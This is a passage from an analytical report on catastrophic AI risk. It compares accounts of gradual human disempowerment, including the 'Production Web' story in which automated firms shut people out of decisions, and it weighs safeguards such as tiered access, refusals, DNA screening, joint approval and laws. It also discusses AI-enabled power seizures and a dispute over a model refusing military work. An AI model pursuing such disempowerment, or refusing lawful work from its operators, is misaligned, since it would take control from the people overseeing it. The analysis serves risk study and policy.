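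This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it does little to reassure people who own nothing. Ownership also protects people only as far as a state is willing to enforce it. People who lose their savings today can go back to work. If their work had no value, they would depend entirely on courts and police to protect what they own. If AI ran the courts and police too, owners would need those institutions to keep serving them even after they stopped being useful to them.

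### Three accounts of the route to catastrophe

Critch and Russell classify AI risks using a method from safety engineering, which divides the ways a machine could fail into branches that together cover every possibility. They divide the risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were united, and whether they acted deliberately. One of their six types, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm for which no single institution is mainly to blame. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether it served those intentions.

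A story called "The Production Web" illustrates this type of harm. In the story, competing companies sell software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they can make deals faster, and together they eventually supply everything they need without human workers. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

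The beginning of the story requires only good decision support and competition, but the end requires robots that can do nearly any job and governments that can't shut down a factory. The story is therefore a poor guide to what AI short of superintelligence could do, although it explains well why no individual manager would stop.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risks, which come through an abrupt and terrible event, from *accumulative* risks, in which less severe harms build up (as described in Jedlička 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). In her accumulative scenario, AI contributes to manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. These weaken society until a series of events leads to a collapse from which it can't recover. None of these harms has to be catastrophic on its own, and present systems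 can already contribute to several of them.

In Bales's *polycrisis* model, AI will cause several kinds of harm that affect each other. Together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, enough for an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes at first that no one actor dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. These assumptions make the model fit AI short of superintelligence better than most accounts of existential risk do.

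A simple example shows how the second claim can be true. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 1,000 patients a day and normally get 500. An epidemic raises the number to 900, and a cyberattack cuts capacity to 600. The hospitals could treat everyone if only one of these events happened, but together they leave 300 people a day without treatment.

Bales describes four ways AI could reduce a society's general ability to cope. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, and repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain. Rich people might be too well protected to notice the problem, and disinformation could make it hard to agree on what was happening. He also accepts that harms can limit each other, for instance if a bad accident leads to careful regulation.

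The third claim is the weakest. Bales suggests that a polycrisis could lead to extreme concentration of power, a world run by competing AI systems that no human controls, or an easier takeover by AI, but he calls all three outcomes speculative. He also sets aside his initial assumptions here, and the last two outcomes need much more capable AI.

| Account | Main question | Route to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
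| Critch and Russell | Who is responsible? | Competition removes people from decisions until nobody can safely stop the system |
| Kasirzadeh | How does the harm build up? | Smaller harms weaken society until it collapses |
| Bales | How do the harms interact? | Several harms together overwhelm society's ability to respond |

These accounts can all apply to the same events, but they differ on separate questions, such as how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone is clearly responsible, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to another. The flash crash had no obvious culprit and was over in minutes. A president who dismantles his country's courts over ten years does accumulative harm, and everybody knows who is responsible. A government that wants to prevent slow damage therefore can't just look for cases where nobody is to blame.

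### Whether institutions would correct themselves

Jedlička's main objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues is that they describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, people mostly watch as society declines, but people have often organised against technology that threatened them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ by region, because the European Union and China have institutions unlike those of the United States and may limit the damage in their own ways.

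The flash crash supports this objection. Within weeks, American regulators began to introduce automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far in a few minutes. The regulators could study a clear failure and had the legal power to change the rules.

A slow decline might give them neither. If wages, trust and public services all get a little worse each year, people can blame immigration, taxes or the last government, and no regulator is responsible for the whole problem. Bales would reply that AI could damage the abilities people need to correct the problem. Competition is also an obstacle, since the first country to restrict AI may be at a disadvantage until others follow.

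Jedlička's examples are also less reassuring than they seem. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and he thinks resistance to AI could grow into serious social conflict. Resistance might prevent gradual disempowerment but lead to civil war. His objection is stronger against the idea of a smooth, worldwide decline, which would require resistance to fail in every major country, than against the claim that AI could cause great harm in some of them.

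### What would count against these accounts

An account of slow decline is hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can claim to have predicted any setback and respond to any improvement by saying the decline hasn't started yet. Bales replies that he is not making a prediction, and compares his work to NASA studying how a space mission could fail, which doesn't require proof that it will. This is a fair defence of studying the risk, but engineers also need some idea of how likely each failure is to decide what to fix first.

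The individual mechanisms are easier to test than the full scenarios. Several observations would count against them:

- *Shared error*: more accurate models turn out to have fewer mistakes in common, or a vote among many models regularly beats the best one.
- *Fast interaction*: automated markets and grids go through many severe shocks, and their failures stay small and local.
- *Competitive pressure*: companies that keep people in charge of important decisions hold on to their customers, or governments take decisions back from AI after it fails and do not fall behind.
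- *Interacting harms*: countries hit by several AI-related problems at once cope about as well as the separate problems would suggest.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough test of the idea that a state serves its people because it needs their work and taxes. Many of them are dictatorships, which fits the idea. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state gets a lot of money from something other than its citizens' labour. But Norway still needs its citizens for nearly all other work, so its example can't show what would happen if AI did that work too.

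## Safeguards and what each leaves open

People can prevent a catastrophe of this kind by removing anything it depends on. A safeguard may act on the operator, the AI, the physical steps, the decision, or the institutions that set the rules for them. In the chain model, each safeguard lowers the chance that an attempt gets past one step. If three independent safeguards each stop half of all attempts, one attempt in eight gets past all of them. But if one official can waive all three, a single misjudgement by that official can remove them all.

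### Identity checks and tiered access

A bank's security team and a gang of thieves may both ask an AI model to find flaws in the same software. If the model's developer can't tell them apart, it has to help both or refuse both. *Tiered access* avoids this by giving people more capable or less restricted models once they have shown who they are and what they want to do.

OpenAI began verifying the identities of cybersecurity workers in February 2026. In April it added tiers in which stronger checks unlock more powerful tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above the default, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes as one for defence and one that also allows offensive work. A help page from OpenAI gives the details:

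| Tier | What changes | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Standard safeguards | Reviewing and patching code |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from several general models, but not from the flagship GPT-6 Astra | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins |
| Daybreak Red | Models specialised for cybersecurity, and fewer refusals from general models, including Astra | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences |

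Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, giving access to only about 40 organisations through a consortium called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a model's documentation without selling the model. By September the company was offering one model in two forms, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

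No published study compares the number of attacks with and without tiered access, and the best evidence is indirect. Commercial models refused to help the lone hacker in Taiwan, which left him with worse tools but didn't stop him.

A check that is very good at judging each applicant can still let an attacker through. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply, ten of them are fronts for attackers, and the check rejects 95% of the fronts and 5% of the honest applicants. There is a 40% chance that at least one front gets in, and about 500 honest organisations lose access. Inviting only 40 well-known companies is much safer, but leaves most hospitals and water suppliers without access to the model.

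Developers therefore have to keep monitoring users they have approved. *Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic monitors its partners for misuse of Mythos Preview but doesn't block their requests. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can't see who is using them or why. Monitoring can lead to a ban or an arrest, but if nothing blocks the request, the first harmful use may succeed before then.

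### How long a restriction lasts

These safeguards can restrict access to an ability only until open-weight models have it too, because the developers of those models can't control who uses them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best private models, which is at the short end of AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber abilities.

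The value of a few months' head start depends on how defenders use it. Suppose trusted organisations use a restricted model to find 1,000 flaws, and attackers get a similar model four months later. If the owners of the affected computers fix half of the remaining flaws each month, the attackers will find about 60 still open. If the owners fix only a tenth each month, the attackers will find more than 650.

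A four-month delay helps less against biological weapons, because developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes much longer. It would help mainly if governments used the time to make the physical steps harder.

### Refusals and usage limits

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate classifiers that block dangerous answers, and ban users who break the rules. These measures can stop an operator even if nobody has checked who they are. But a model often can't verify what a user says the work is for, and in the nuclear studies, refusals could depend on how a question was worded. Developers also can't enforce refusals or bans when an open-weight model runs on somebody else's computer.

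Refusals could matter most when someone tries to seize power. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and replacing them with AI systems would remove that protection unless the AI systems refused too. Someone would still have to decide what the AI should refuse to do. In 2026 the US government and one of its suppliers went to court over that question.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

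Anthropic refused to drop its limits in February 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from Pentagon contracts.

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a model that might refuse to work, and it feared that people could die if the model refused during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. A democratic argument also supports the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a government that misuses its army but have no say in who runs Anthropic.

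Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was using a law meant for hostile foreign actors to punish the company for its public statements on AI safety. Anthropic also warned that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A promise to obey the law may also be a weak limit when the law is out of date, as Davidson feared the law on military robots might be.

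In August a federal court in California struck down one of the two designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found that the designation was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

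The results differed partly because the two laws describe the threat differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the second covers "any person" who might. The majority in Washington held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

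On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 20 November that it was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

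Anthropic's limits have achieved little as a safeguard so far. The company lost its contract over them, but the Pentagon can buy AI from others, as it turned to Palantir after Google left Project Maven. A supplier can constrain a state only if the state has no good alternative, or if a law sets the same limits for every supplier. The limits would not have prevented the strike on Minab either, because human commanders approved it and the weapon was not fully autonomous.

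The dispute could also discourage other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government might now use the same law against any American company whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, but a smaller company might not be able to afford to refuse.

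### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Making a virus from its genetic sequence requires DNA, which laboratories often order from specialised companies. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and refuse suspicious orders. These checks work even if an AI has given the customer perfect advice.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and that companies were using screening software within a few years. In April 2024 the US government told federally funded life sciences researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace these rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework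 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Researchers with federal funding for the life sciences may buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
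- Suppliers and screening services must report suspicious orders to the authorities.
- New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

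The policy does not cover companies, laboratories or individuals without federal money, although some suppliers may decide to screen everyone. It encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back older benchtop machines but doesn't require them to. NIST has to write the standards and test the software, but is not guaranteed enough money to do so. A future administration could also change the policy without asking Congress.

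Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close some of these gaps. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the House bill has been in committee since its introduction in August. If neither passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one. NTI wants a single law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is.

Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders has unusually broad support. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, so support isn't limited to AI companies, which may find it convenient to recommend rules for another industry. A law would keep the DNA companies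 from losing business to competitors that skip the checks.

An American rule can't bind a foreign supplier that has no American customers, so rules in other countries matter too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Foreign suppliers may also adopt American standards to keep selling in the United States.

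Evidence on how well screening works is mixed. In October 2025 a study in *Science* found a gap in the software that suppliers use, although the researchers did not show that the sequences the software missed would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. This suggests that they can repair the software quickly, but that someone must keep testing it.

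*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order.

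If the group with poor laboratory skills in the chain model had to order DNA from a supplier chosen at random, a 72% chance of being caught would cut its chance of success with AI from 0.18% to 0.05%, close to the 0.03% it had without AI. This estimate is optimistic because attackers would not choose at random, and skilled attackers may have other sources of DNA. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, calls screening only one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

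### Rules for the decision

Rules for important decisions can give a reviewer the time, information and authority that effective human control requires.

A *minimum review time* limits how many decisions an organisation can make. At two hours per target, the twenty analysts in the Minab example could approve only 100 a day, however many the software proposed, so commanders would have to choose the targets that matter most. Analysts could still fail to pay attention during those two hours, and the rule is no use to a president who has ten minutes before missiles land.

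*A second source* helps only if it is independent of the AI and its data. In the earlier example, where the reviewer used the same false records as the AI, 1.6% of cases ended in an error. An independent source that exposed 90% of the errors caused by false records would reduce this to 0.25%.

The Israeli army reportedly had a rule of this kind for Lavender, the system it used in Gaza. According to Computer Weekly, two sources said the army had required two pieces of intelligence from people to confirm each prediction, but dropped the rule at the start of the war. Organisations are most likely to suspend a slow rule in an emergency, when mistakes can do the most harm.

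*Joint approval* requires more than one person to agree to an action. If two people each approve a wrong action 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve it 1% of the time. But if each rejects a justified action 10% of the time, they will block 19% of justified actions. Joint approval therefore suits irreversible actions that can wait, such as a planned strike, better than it suits urgent defence.

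The best-known example of a second person acting as a safeguard is from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American warships were dropping signalling charges around a Soviet submarine, and its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, is said to have persuaded him not to, though historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. In the United States, two people must be present for much of the work with nuclear weapons, but the president alone can order their use.

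*Records* should show what the AI recommended, which sources it used, what warnings appeared and how long each person spent on the decision. Investigators could then tell a software error from a reckless approval, which is still hard to do for Minab. Officers may also be more careful if they know their names will appear beside every warning they override. But records can't undo the first disaster, and the organisation that caused it may be able to keep them secret, as the Pentagon has so far done with its Minab inquiry.

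### Laws and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also say how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require an independent audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

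The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, report serious incidents, and reduce systemic risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model and test it, but the Act does not require an independent auditor to approve a model before its release.

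The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are better suited to preventing misuse by small groups than by states. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 exempts lawful activity of the federal government. Limits on AI-assisted targeting and nuclear advice therefore come mostly from the armed forces' own rules, the laws of war and political promises, such as those to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

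### When safeguards conflict

Restricting the best AI to a few users makes attacks by small groups less likely, but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. One of the three routes to a coup depends on this exclusive access. Open-weight models make the restriction less useful against criminals, but also limit how long a government or company can stay far ahead of its opponents. If open-weight models are four months behind the best ones, a hospital that patches its computers slowly may still be vulnerable when criminals get them, but a president also has less time to use exclusive access against the legislature.

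Developers could reduce this conflict by giving restricted models to institutions that can check each other, including courts, legislatures and allied governments. Each new user adds some risk of theft or misuse, but a group of 40 rival institutions is much less likely to conspire than one president and his staff. How widely to share a model also depends on what it can do, because exclusive access to a system that finds software flaws is less dangerous politically than to one that plans campaigns or directs an army.

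Rules that require human approval can stop a machine that mistakes a school for a barracks, provided the person who approves the strike has good information, but they can't stop a commander who wants to hit the school. The spies behind the GTG-1002 campaign approved the most important steps of their attacks themselves, so such a rule would not have stopped them.

A malicious operator is more likely to be stopped by something outside his control, such as a colleague who can refuse or a supplier who reports his order. An AI that refuses illegal orders could also stop him, but the same AI might obstruct an honest commander in an emergency, as the Pentagon feared. No setting is best for both cases, so a government has to decide for each use which danger is greater. For example, soldiers could die if an AI refused to identify an incoming missile, but they would seldom die because it refused to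 fire on unarmed protesters.

Sentinel Bio wants companies and governments to limit what they publish about DNA screening, so that would-be attackers are unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. But if the results are secret, the public can't tell whether screening works. Independent inspectors with access to confidential results could help, though people would have to trust them.

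The table gives a rough judgement of how much each safeguard helps in each scenario. "Laws" refers to the rules in force in late 2026.

| Scenario | Tiered access | Refusals and usage limits | Physical barriers | Review and joint approval | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group makes a pathogen | Delays expert help by months | Some help, but not on open-weight models | Most promising, if all suppliers screen | No help, because the attackers approve the plan | Developers must assess the risk |
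| Few people direct many cyber agents | Gives defenders time to patch | Some help, but not on open-weight models | Backups and manual controls limit the damage | No help against the attackers | Developers must report serious incidents |
| AI-assisted targeting | Little help, because armies can get access | Some help, if suppliers agree on limits | Weapon stocks limit the number of strikes | Most promising, if the second source is independent | AI laws mostly exempt armies |
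| AI advice in a nuclear crisis | Little help | Little help against a false warning | Missiles that survive an attack give leaders time | Very useful, but there may be only minutes | Non-binding promises |
| Seizure of power | May help the plotters | Very useful, if the plotters can't change the AI | Machines need technicians, which matters more for long rule | Useful, if the other people are free to refuse | Useful while courts stay independent |
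| Many human-AI systems at once | Little help | Little help, because each action looks reasonable | Automatic pauses can stop some failures | Useful, but competition shortens reviews | Mostly cover one developer or system at a time |
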